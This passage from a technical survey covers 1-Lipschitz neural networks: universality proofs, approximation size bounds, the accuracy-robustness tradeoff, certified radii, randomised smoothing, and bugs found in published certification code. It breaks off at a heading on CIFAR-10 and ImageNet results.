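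GroupSort networks have the second property because a single linear layer can match two values. They have the first because two networks can be placed side by side, with a final MaxMin layer that sorts their outputs so that the larger or the smaller one can be kept. The combined network must still obey the norm constraints. Placing one matrix above another does not increase the maximum norm, because each row counts separately, but it can increase the spectral norm by a factor of √2, for instance when both matrices are the identity. Anil and colleagues therefore used the maximum norm for every layer after the first, and left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral norms of at most 1 are universal.

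### ReLU networks that are universal

Residual layers avoid the loss of slope without a new activation. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b), which include the convex potential layer. With τ = 2 and W = (−1, 1)/√2, such a layer turns (x₁, x₂) into

$$\big(x_1+\max(0,x_2-x_1),\ x_2-\max(0,x_2-x_1)\big)=\big(\max(x_1,x_2),\ \min(x_1,x_2)\big).$$

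A residual ReLU layer can thus compute MaxMin. Every continuous piecewise linear function with one output is a maximum of minima of affine functions, so these networks can exactly compute every such function that is 1-Lipschitz. Universality follows because 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear functions can approximate every other 1-Lipschitz function.

Murari and colleagues' first theorem puts no norm constraint on the initial linear map and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce. Their second theorem puts explicit constraints on every part of the network, and its networks need only d + 3 neurons per layer for d inputs. Each network carries a copy of the input through all its layers and computes one linear piece at a time, so a more complicated function needs more depth rather than more width. For functions with several outputs, they proved that similar networks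 can approximate the target, but those networks may not be 1-Lipschitz.

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described the case of several outputs as unknown. A month later, Goujon (2026) settled it for Euclidean distances in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, proving that plain ReLU networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz map, with any number of inputs and outputs. Goujon developed the proof with help from a language model and had it checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

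The function |x| illustrates the idea. Place the input in the plane as (x, 0), so that positive and negative inputs lie on opposite halves of the horizontal axis. The network has to bring both halves to the upper vertical axis, at height |x|. It can do this in J small steps, each turning both halves upwards by an angle of 90°/J. A step moves each point to the nearest point on the next ray, which multiplies its distance from the origin by cos(90°/J). The final height is

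$$\cos^J(90°/J)\cdot|x|.$$

The factor is 0.5 for J = 2, about 0.88 for J = 10 and about 0.988 for J = 100.

Each step projects points onto half-planes, which ReLU layers can do. The network rotates the plane so that the movement is along one coordinate, clips that coordinate and rotates back. Clipping uses min(t, β) = β − max(0, β − t). The other coordinate passes through unchanged, because max(0, t + B) − B equals t whenever t ≥ −B. The network loses gradient only in the direction it clips, and many small steps lose very little in total.

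For a general target f, Goujon takes a dense finite set of inputs $x_i$ and moves each $(x_i,0)$ towards $(0,f(x_i))$ in the same way. The total shrinkage is at most π²/(8J). Since the network and f are both 1-Lipschitz, a network that fits f closely on this set also fits it closely everywhere.

This is consistent with the result about full slope, because every linear piece of the network for |x| has a slope slightly below 1. It is also consistent with the maximum-norm result, because a 45° rotation has a maximum norm of √2. But Goujon's theorem disproves Huster and colleagues' remark that their limit also applies to spectral norms. They reasoned that the spectral norm never exceeds the maximum norm, which is false for a column of n ones, whose spectral norm is √n and whose maximum norm is 1.

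The theorem also answers the question that Anil and colleagues left open. MaxMin sends (t, 0) to (max(0, t), min(0, t)), so a GroupSort network can reproduce any ReLU network by adding zeros before each sort and dropping half the outputs afterwards. Neither operation increases the spectral norm of a weight matrix.

| Networks | Constraint on the layers | Outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | maximum norm at most 1 | one | cannot approximate \|x\| (Huster and colleagues) |
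| ReLU | spectral norm at most 1 | any number, Euclidean norm | universal (Goujon) |
| GroupSort | first layer adapted to the input norm, then maximum norm at most 1 | one | universal (Anil and colleagues) |
| GroupSort | maximum norm at most 1 | any number, maximum norm | universal (Anil and colleagues) |
| Residual ReLU, width d + 3 | separate limits on blocks of weights | one | universal, Euclidean inputs (Murari and colleagues) |

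Goujon's proof does not bound the depth or width required, and universality does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. ReLU's poor results in the cone experiment therefore still matter for networks of ordinary depth.

### How large the network must be

Because of the metric entropy, the stored weights of any architecture must take up at least on the order of $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ bits in total. For L = 10 and any accuracy finer than 0.1, the earlier count gave at least 2,500 bits for two inputs and about 10¹⁷ bits for ten. With 16-bit weights, that means at least 157 weights for two inputs and about 6 × 10¹⁵ for ten.

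Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, showed that greater depth can reduce the number of weights needed to approximate Lipschitz functions on the unit cube, when the network itself need not obey a Lipschitz bound. A network of fixed depth can interpolate between the target's values on a grid, with one small block of neurons for each grid point. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ weights to reach an error of ε. A network with only 2d + 10 neurons per layer, but a depth proportional to the number of weights, needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this reduces the number of weights from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰, ignoring constants.

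The deep network has fewer weights, but they must encode just as much information. If a function that takes 10²⁰ bits is encoded in 10¹⁰ weights, each weight must hold about 10¹⁰ bits. Yarotsky's construction packs information this way by interpolating on a coarse grid and then storing the remaining correction for each patch of the cube in the digits of a single weight, which the deep layers decode. An arbitrarily small change in the target can make these weights jump. Yarotsky proved that such jumps are unavoidable for any rate faster than $\varepsilon^{-d}$.

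In the worst case, a ReLU network needs at least order $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ weights, even with unlimited precision. To approximate all the patterns of up and down bumps, an architecture must produce every combination of signs in about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ cells, so its VC dimension must be at least of that order. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with $W$ weights is at most of order $W^2$, so $W$ must be at least of order $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$.

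*Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021) shows that width and depth contribute almost equally to accuracy. For a Lipschitz target with a fixed number of inputs d, networks of width N and depth K reach an error of order $(N^2K^2\ln N)^{-1/d}$. With ten inputs, halving the error takes about 32 times the width or depth.

These rates are useful here only if the approximating network need not be far steeper than its target, and a result quoted in *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) limits how steep it has to be. About $\varepsilon^{-d}$ weights, times a factor of order ln(1/ε) + d, are enough to approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on the cube. The network's output then changes by at most 10d times the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs, however small ε is.

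Networks with an exact Lipschitz bound of 1 might still need more neurons. Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2020), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, gave the first size bound for networks with this guarantee. For d ≥ 2 and Euclidean inputs, on the order of $(2\sqrt d/\varepsilon)^{d^2}$ neurons are enough. With ten inputs, the exponent is 100, compared with 10 for unconstrained networks of small depth. But this is only an upper bound and reflects their method of proof.

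In the maximum norm, the McShane–Whitney formula leads to a much smaller GroupSort network. Divide the cube into $(L/2\varepsilon)^d$ cells with centres $x_i$ and use

$$u(x)=\min_i\big(f(x_i)+L\,\|x-x_i\|_\infty\big).$$

Every x is within ε/L of some centre, so u lies between f and f + 2ε, and u − ε is within ε of f. The maximum-norm distance to a centre is the largest of 2d affine functions, so the network only has to compute maxima and minima. It needs on the order of $d\,(L/2\varepsilon)^d$ neurons, and its only adjustable numbers are the $(L/2\varepsilon)^d$ values $f(x_i)$, one for each bit in the metric-entropy lower bound. For the maximum norm, then, guaranteeing the Lipschitz bound exactly adds little to the size that the class already requires.

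### Classification: the boundary is free, the margin is not

A regression network must produce the right values, but a classifier only needs to give the right class the highest score. Dividing all the scores by the network's Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions, which is why a 1-Lipschitz network could reach 99.96% training accuracy even on random labels.

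Béthune and colleagues proved that 1-Lipschitz functions can represent essentially any decision boundary. One such function is the *signed distance* to the boundary, which is positive on one side, negative on the other, and has slope 1 almost everywhere. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve, and the network followed the sharp corners closely. Kitouni and colleagues similarly fitted a wavy circle with zero training loss. If two classes are a positive distance apart, some 1-Lipschitz network separates them without error.

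But rescaling shrinks the margin. The margin of the ResNet-56 classifier mentioned earlier falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from one image, so if we rescale the margin to be 1-Lipschitz, it can be at most about 0.07 at that image. The prediction is as fragile as before, but the small margin now shows this.

The problem is worse if we know only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Dividing a margin of 10 by AlexNet's product bound of 36 million gives a certified radius of about 0.0000003, which is correct but too small to be useful.

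Small margins also make training harder. Suppose two examples with opposite labels are 0.1 apart. A 1-Lipschitz score with values of 0.05 and −0.05 classifies both correctly, but its standard cross-entropy loss is 0.668, barely below the 0.693 for a score of 0. Béthune and colleagues argue that the default scaling of the loss, rather than a lack of suitable functions, partly explains the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks in earlier work.

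A 1-Lipschitz score cannot certify a radius larger than the input's distance from the decision boundary, and the signed distance to the boundary achieves this maximum. How much accuracy a classifier must give up for robustness therefore depends on how far an accurate boundary can stay from the data.

### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness can require lower accuracy and constructed a simple distribution to prove it. The label y is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the many weak features is Gaussian with a small mean ηy and variance 1.

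With 3,072 weak features and η = 0.054, the sign of their average gives the correct label 99.9% of the time, because averaging removes most of the noise. But an adversary who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.108, can reverse the shift and reduce this classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate and withstands any change smaller than 1.

No classifier has both advantages. After the adversary's change, an example of class 1 has weak features exactly like those of class −1. Its strong feature usually still points to class 1, but 5% of genuine class −1 examples look the same. A classifier that is almost always right on ordinary data must therefore assign most of these inputs to class −1. Its accuracy under attack is at most 19 times its ordinary error rate, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under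 attack.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues objected in 2020 that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They found that images with different labels in several standard datasets were separated by more than twice the size of the perturbations researchers normally test. The function from the discussion of nearest neighbours, which compares the distances to the two classes, is therefore accurate and robust on all these images. Yang and colleagues concluded that the observed loss of accuracy comes from training methods that don't find such functions or that generalise poorly.

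In similar earlier measurements, Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.392 from the nearest image of another class in the maximum norm. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the corresponding distance is 0.980. Half of 0.392 is about six times the common perturbation size of 8/255.

The two arguments are compatible because they make opposite assumptions about whether the classes overlap after the perturbation. But distances within a dataset are weak evidence about which assumption holds, because random points in high dimensions are usually far apart. If we draw 50,000 examples from the distribution above, with its 3,072 weak features, almost certainly every pair will be more than 3 apart in the maximum norm, about 14 times the separation needed for a perturbation of 0.108. This dataset would easily pass the separation test, even though robustness provably reduces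 accuracy on new examples. Huster and colleagues themselves expected that a function built from distances to the training points would generalise poorly.

Human vision is better evidence for Yang and colleagues' conclusion. People still recognise images after changes of 8/255, which are hard to see, so an accurate and robust way of classifying them exists at that perturbation size. This does not mean that a network can learn it from 50,000 examples.

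Requiring a sufficiently large certified radius does reduce accuracy. Once the required radius exceeds half the distance between two images with different labels, no classifier can be correct and robust on both. Béthune and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the goal is to maximize the average certified radius, counting the radius of a misclassified example as negative. The best 1-Lipschitz function for this goal can misclassify almost half of all inputs, even when the classes do not overlap.

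## How a Lipschitz bound certifies a prediction against small perturbations

Dividing the winning class's lead by the fastest rate at which it can shrink gives a certified radius, within which the prediction cannot change. For two classes and a single L-Lipschitz score f, the lead is |f(x)| and the radius is |f(x)|/L, because no shorter perturbation can bring the score to zero.

### Several classes

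With several classes, a function F returns one score per class. Let y be the predicted class, m(x) its margin over the runner-up, and L the Lipschitz constant of F in the Euclidean norm. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that

$$r(x)=\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

is a certified radius. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) has a short proof. Write $e_j$ for the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The lead of y over another class j is then the inner product $\langle e_y-e_j,F(x)\rangle$. The vector $e_y-e_j$ has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most

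$$\sqrt2\,\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|\le\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

If this is less than m(x), class y still leads every other class.

The factor √2 comes from the smallest change in the score vector that closes the gap between two scores. Lowering the winner by t and raising the runner-up by t closes a gap of 2t, while the vector moves √2·t in the Euclidean norm. If we measure both inputs and scores in a p-norm, the factor is $2^{1/q}$ with 1/p + 1/q = 1, as Brau and colleagues state. This is 2 for the maximum norm and 1 for the sum of absolute values.

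Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives a CIFAR-10 image a score of 2.1 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and less for every other class. The margin is 0.7, so the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.495. On the usual 0–255 scale, this covers a change of 126 levels in a single colour value, or of 2 levels in all 3,072 values at once. If the network were 10-Lipschitz, the same scores would give a certified radius of only 0.0495.

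Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary ResNet-56 described earlier has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. Its margin is 30 times smaller, but its prediction is guaranteed to hold for more than three times the distance at which the ResNet-56 fails.

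Certificates are useful only if the margins are large enough, so training has to aim for large margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class during training, where c is the desired radius. The correct class then scores highest only if its original score exceeds every other by more than √2·c·L, which is the condition for a certified radius above c.

### When the certificate equals the true distance

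A certified radius can't exceed the distance from x to the decision boundary. If f is a 1-Lipschitz two-class score and b is the nearest boundary point, then f(b) = 0, and the certified radius is |f(x)| = |f(x) − f(b)| ≤ ‖x − b‖. The radius equals this distance only if |f| decreases at rate 1 along the whole segment from x to b.

The signed distance function has this property everywhere. Béthune and colleagues point out that it also gives the shortest successful attack. Its gradient has length 1 and points directly away from the nearest boundary point, or towards it where the score is negative, so the step −f(x)∇f(x) reaches that point.

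A score whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere can still give a certificate smaller than the distance to the boundary. For example, suppose a score on the real line rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls to 0.5 at x = 1.5 and then rises again, always with slope 1 or −1. At x = 1.5 the certificate is 0.5, but the boundary is 1.5 away. Brau and colleagues show that if a smooth score has a gradient of length 1 throughout an open region containing the boundary, it equals the signed distance to the boundary at points close to it.

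For most networks, the certificate understates the true distance because the network's scores flatten out in places and the known L may be larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Finding the exact distance requires a complete verifier, a program that either proves that no harmful perturbation of a given size exists or finds one. For ReLU networks, this verification problem is NP-complete. Attacking the network takes less computation, and a successful attack gives an upper bound on the true distance, while the certificate gives a lower bound.

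Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, ran this check on a handwritten-digit network trained to have large certificates. They certified 95.74% of the test predictions at a radius of 0.3, and their attacks failed to change 97.46%. At most 1.72% of the predictions were therefore stable but uncertified, so this check can certify nearly all stable predictions when the network is trained for it.

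### Half the distance between two points

No method can certify a large radius around every point if points of different classes lie close together. Suppose a classifier assigns different classes to x and x′, which are a distance D apart, and certifies radii r and r′ around them. If r + r′ were greater than D, some point on the line between x and x′ would lie within r of x and within r′ of x′, and the classifier would have to give that point both classes. So r + r′ ≤ D, and the smaller radius is at most D/2.

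This argument doesn't use Lipschitz constants, so it applies to every kind of certificate. The nearest-neighbour score that compares distances to the two classes reaches the limit, because it certifies a radius of D/2 at both points in the closest pair of training points with opposite labels.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier, even one with no Lipschitz bound, into a new classifier whose predictions can be certified. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the certified radius that most later work uses. The proof treats the problem as a statistical test, but the result also follows from a Lipschitz bound.

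Let h(x) be 1 if the base classifier assigns x to a given class and 0 otherwise. Let ĥ(x) be the average of h under the noise, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then

$$x\mapsto\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))\quad\text{is}\quad\tfrac1\sigma\text{-Lipschitz}$$

in the Euclidean norm. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove this as follows, with σ = 1:

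1. Let Z be the noise and u a direction of length 1. Differentiating the Gaussian density shows that ĥ changes in direction u at the rate $\mathbb E[h(x+Z)\,(u\cdot Z)]$.
2. Suppose ĥ(x) = p. Among all functions h with values between 0 and 1 and average p, the rate is largest when h is 1 exactly where u·Z is largest. That region is a half-space, and the rate is then $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where φ is the standard normal density.
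3. By the chain rule, the rate for $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h)$ is the rate for ĥ divided by $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so it is at most 1.

For other values of σ, the Lipschitz bound is 1/σ, which follows from measuring distances in units of σ. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) independently proved the same bound in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*.

Now let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the two most likely classes under noise. Each transformed score can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so their difference changes by at most 2/σ, and the certified radius is

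$$R=\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the bound applies to each score separately, not to the whole vector of scores. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. A linear base classifier attains this limit because its decision boundary is a hyperplane.

The transformation matters most for confident predictions. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.99, the transformed average certifies a radius of 0.5 · 2.33, or about 1.16. The untransformed average ĥ is also Lipschitz, with constant about 0.4/σ, but it certifies a radius of only 0.61. The radius from ĥ can't exceed 1.25σ however confident the prediction is, while the radius from the transformed average has no such limit.

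The choice of noise depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. If each coordinate receives uniform noise between −λ and λ, the plain average is 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in the sum of absolute values, because moving an interval of width 2λ by t replaces at most a fraction t/(2λ) of it. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) builds on this bound to certify predictions without random sampling.

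### Sampling compared with one forward pass

For a neural network, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly under Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues ran the base network on 100 noisy copies of each image to choose a class, then on 100,000 more to find a lower confidence bound for $p_A$. They used 1 minus that bound as an upper bound for $p_B$. One certificate took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a graphics card of the time. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a single forward pass, then one subtraction and one division to compute the certificate.

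The sampling procedure could also issue false certificates. Its failure probability was up to 0.1% per image, so on average up to ten of 10,000 images could receive one. A correctly computed Lipschitz certificate has no such failure probability.

The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies. A larger σ raises this limit, but the base network then has to recognise noisier images, which lowers accuracy at small radii.

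Predictions without certificates need far fewer noisy copies of the input. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues made each prediction from 100 noisy copies of the image in 0.15 seconds, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote between classes was too close.

Estimating $p_B$ separately can give a larger radius, but requires more careful statistics. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, show by a counterexample that it is wrong to split the allowed failure probability between just two classes when the same data determine which two to compare. Dividing it among all the classes is safe, but wasteful for ImageNet's 1,000. Their method uses the first batch of samples to merge unlikely classes, which typically leaves three to five groups.

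Smoothing does have one large advantage, which is that the base network can be anything, even a transformer with standard attention.

### Local Lipschitz bounds

A global Lipschitz constant L must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. For example, the score min(x, 1) on the real line has a global constant of 1. At x = 10 the score is 1, so this constant certifies a radius of only 1, although the decision boundary is 10 away and the score is flat for most of that distance.

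A local bound avoids much of this loss. If F has Lipschitz constant $L_s$ within distance s of x, then

$$\min\Big(s,\ \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L_s}\Big)$$

is a certified radius. The minimum is necessary because $L_s$ says nothing about points farther than s away. In the example, which has a single score and therefore no √2, s = 9 gives a local constant of 0 and a certified radius of 9. With s = 9.5 the region includes part of the slope, and the certificate drops back to 1. A local method therefore has to choose s well.

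The gain from using a local estimate instead of the product bound depends heavily on the network. Delattre and colleagues searched for the steepest slope within 0.15 of the input. For an ordinary ResNet-110, the search gave 235, while the product bound was 23 billion. For LiResNet, a network built for Lipschitz certificates, the search gave 22 and the product bound was 37. Training the ResNet-110 on images with strong noise reduced its local estimate to 3.8 but raised its product bound to 132 billion.

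These local figures aren't valid for certificates, because a search can miss the steepest slopes and so underestimate $L_s$. Computing the exact local constant is NP-complete, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), so upper bounds are the practical option. One way to obtain them is to delete the weights of neurons whose outputs stay constant throughout the region before computing the norms. Clipping each ReLU at an upper limit makes more neurons constant.

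*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes such upper bounds and tests them on handwritten digits. The average certified radius was 6.14 times the one obtained from the global product bound of 236. However, the method requires a separate calculation around each input, so a single forward pass is no longer enough to certify a prediction.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently classifies an image of a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees only that the network also classifies nearby images as dogs. A classifier that always returns the same class has an infinite certified radius everywhere. Researchers therefore usually report *certified robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

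The radius also depends on a norm, which may be a poor measure of the changes that matter. A Euclidean radius of 0.24 on CIFAR-10 covers a shift of only one level out of 255 in every colour value. Salman and colleagues used the √d conversion between the norms to turn a Euclidean radius of 0.435 into maximum-norm certificates for shifts of 2 levels.

Changes that preserve an image's meaning can be much larger. If the left half of a 32 × 32 picture is black and the right half is white, moving the dividing line by one pixel changes 96 colour values from one extreme to the other, a Euclidean distance of √96, or about 9.8. That is about 40 times the radius of 0.24, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Certificates this small therefore guarantee almost nothing about predictions under shifts, rotations or changes in lighting.

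### Segmentation and text

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. The margin formula gives each pixel ω its own certified radius $r_\omega$, but taken together these radii underestimate the network's robustness, because one perturbation has to change all the pixels at once. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, count how many pixels a perturbation of size ε can change.

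An L-Lipschitz network turns the perturbation into a change of at most Lε in the whole set of scores. Changing pixel ω takes a change of at least $Lr_\omega$ in that pixel's scores. Different pixels have different scores, so in the Euclidean norm the squares add up, and a set of pixels can change together only if

$$\sum_\omega r_\omega^2\le\varepsilon^2.$$

To find the largest such set, one sorts the pixels by radius and adds their squared radii, smallest first, until the sum would exceed ε². If 10,000 pixels each have a radius of 0.1 and ε = 1, the separate certificates allow all of them to change, but the joint certificate allows at most 100.

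Massena and colleagues computed such certificates for 1,024 × 1,024 images of street scenes in less than 0.1 seconds each. They found that their approach was about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing and gave comparable certificates. The joint bound is still pessimistic because it allows for every change of scores of size Lε, including changes that no input can produce.

Text has no natural Euclidean distance, so a certificate can use edit distance instead. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and others that bounds the Lipschitz constant of each layer with respect to an extended form of edit distance. A single forward pass then gives a certified radius measured in edits. A radius of 2.4, for example, would mean that one or two edits cannot change the prediction. Such a certificate isn't always desirable, because replacing "now" with "not" takes one edit and can reverse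 a sentence's meaning.

### Errors in computed certificates

The proofs above assume that L is an upper bound. Programs that compute L can return a value that is too small, which makes the certified radii too large.

The power method, which spectral normalisation uses, has this problem because its estimate ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ never exceeds ‖W‖. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose norm is 2, the estimates starting from v = (1, 1) are 1.58, then 1.955, then 1.997, but starting from v = (0, 1) they stay at 1.

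*Gram iteration* approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces W with WᵀW, which squares the spectral norm each time. It then takes the Frobenius norm of the result and undoes the squaring with square roots. Since the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, every step gives an upper bound. For the same matrix, the values are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001.

Tobler and colleagues found more serious errors in the published code for GloRo, a 2021 method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. GloRo trains networks to have large certificates and adds an extra output that should win whenever a prediction isn't certifiably stable. The code had three faults:

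- To avoid dividing by zero, it added a small constant during the power method. For layers with small weights, this made the estimated norm far too low.
- When all the scores were equal, it certified the prediction at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary.
- For extremely small weights, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of 0 and therefore unlimited certificates.

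Tobler and colleagues exploited the added constant by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubling those of the next. This doesn't change the product of the two layers' norms, but GloRo's code then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images.

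Their replacement uses Gram iteration and exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and they proved the code correct with Dafny, a program verifier. The share of images both correctly classified and certified was at most 0.22 percentage points lower than with GloRo's own estimates. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds.

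Even there, the guarantee has a gap because the proof assumes exact real arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its results at every layer, so its scores can differ slightly from those in the theorem. Brau and colleagues raise a similar concern about LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic.

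## Measured accuracy and certified robustness

Training a 1-Lipschitz network for larger certified radii usually lowers its accuracy. The loss function largely determines by how much.

### How the loss sets the balance

If two examples with opposite labels are 0.1 apart, a 1-Lipschitz score can give them margins of only 0.05 each. At the usual temperature of τ = 1, these margins barely reduce the cross-entropy loss. At τ = 100, they reduce it from 0.693, its value at zero margin, to 0.007. Training at a high temperature therefore reduces the loss mostly by classifying close pairs correctly, and increasing margins far beyond 0.05 reduces it little further.

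At a low temperature, the loss is almost linear in the score:

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-\tau yf(x)}\big)\approx\ln2-\frac{\tau}{2}\,yf(x).$$

Minimising it then amounts to maximising the average of yf(x), which is the average certified radius with the radius of each misclassified example counted as negative. The hinge loss, max(0, m − yf(x)), offers a similar choice through its margin m. Once yf(x) reaches m, increasing it further does not reduce the loss, so a small m favours accuracy and a large m favours radius.

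Béthune and colleagues describe the classifiers at the two ends of the tradeoff between accuracy and certified robustness. The classifier at the accurate end is the signed distance to the boundary of the best possible classifier, which always predicts the likelier class. No equally accurate classifier has a better worst-case guarantee. The classifier at the robust end is the 1-Lipschitz function with the highest mean certificate. If both classes are equally common, that mean is half the Wasserstein-1 distance between them. A Wasserstein GAN, a type of image generator, trains a second network to approximate this 1-Lipschitz function.

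A small example on the real line shows why the second function can be inaccurate. Suppose 60% of the negative examples are at 0 and 40% at 2, while 40% of the positive examples are at 1 and 60% at 3. A zigzag score with the values −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 at 0, 1, 2 and 3 classifies everything correctly, with a mean certificate of 0.5. The straight line f(x) = x − 0.5 has a mean certificate of 0.7, the highest possible, but it misclassifies the negative examples at 2, which are 20% of the data. Shifting the line up or down doesn't change the mean certificate and never brings the error below 20%.

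Béthune and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 by training one small architecture at six temperatures, without data augmentation. The table gives percentages of the test images, and the last column shows how many the network still classified correctly under a gradient-based attack.

| τ | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 | Correct under attack, 36/255 |
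|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 53.5 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 48.2 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 43.4 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 39.5 |

The radii are Euclidean distances of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, and each has a different best temperature. The certificates also become tighter as τ falls. At τ = 8, the attack left 52.5% of the images correctly classified, but the certificates covered only 30.8%. At τ = 0.25, the two figures were 2.5 points apart. A stronger attack might narrow the gap at τ = 8, but some of the uncertified robustness at high temperatures is probably real.

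Tuning the parameters of cross-entropy, the hinge loss or a mixture of the hinge loss and the mean certificate moved an even smaller network, trained with data augmentation, along a curve that trades accuracy against CRA at 36/255. At the most accurate end of the curve, the network reached 88.2% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, larger networks improved the trade-off along the whole curve. The starting temperature hardly mattered there. Two networks that started at τ = 1 and τ = 4 and finished at τ = 2 agreed on 93% of the validation images, although each was only about 77% accurate.

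### Losses in current use

Unlike plain cross-entropy, most losses for Lipschitz networks build a target radius ε into the scores. The simplest subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, which has the same effect as raising the wrong classes' scores, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did. Prach and Lampert added a temperature that divides the scores, so a large temperature acts like a small τ. According to Brau and colleagues, a larger temperature improves CRA at large radii but lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed images.

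GloRo adds an extra class instead. If y is the class with the highest score, the extra class receives the score

$$F_\bot(x)=\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)+\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon,$$

and training applies cross-entropy to all the outputs. The extra class wins exactly when the certificate fails to reach ε. For the earlier image with scores of 2.1 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog", and L = 1, its score is 1.82 at ε = 0.3, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.5 its score is 2.107, and it wins. The correct label is always a real class, so training lowers the extra class's probability.

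With a fixed offset, the correct class must have the same lead over every wrong class, including those that are not close. EMMA, a 2023 loss, adjusts the offset for each wrong class and each example, so that it requires the large radius against the class that is close.

A different approach rewards large margins directly by subtracting a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, found that the gradient of this extra term is discontinuous and can dominate training. They also prove a lower bound on the margin loss that rises as the Rademacher complexity of the network class falls. They argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every example a large margin. Their *logit annealing* loss therefore reduces the reward for examples whose margin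 is already large, which leaves more capacity for the rest.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

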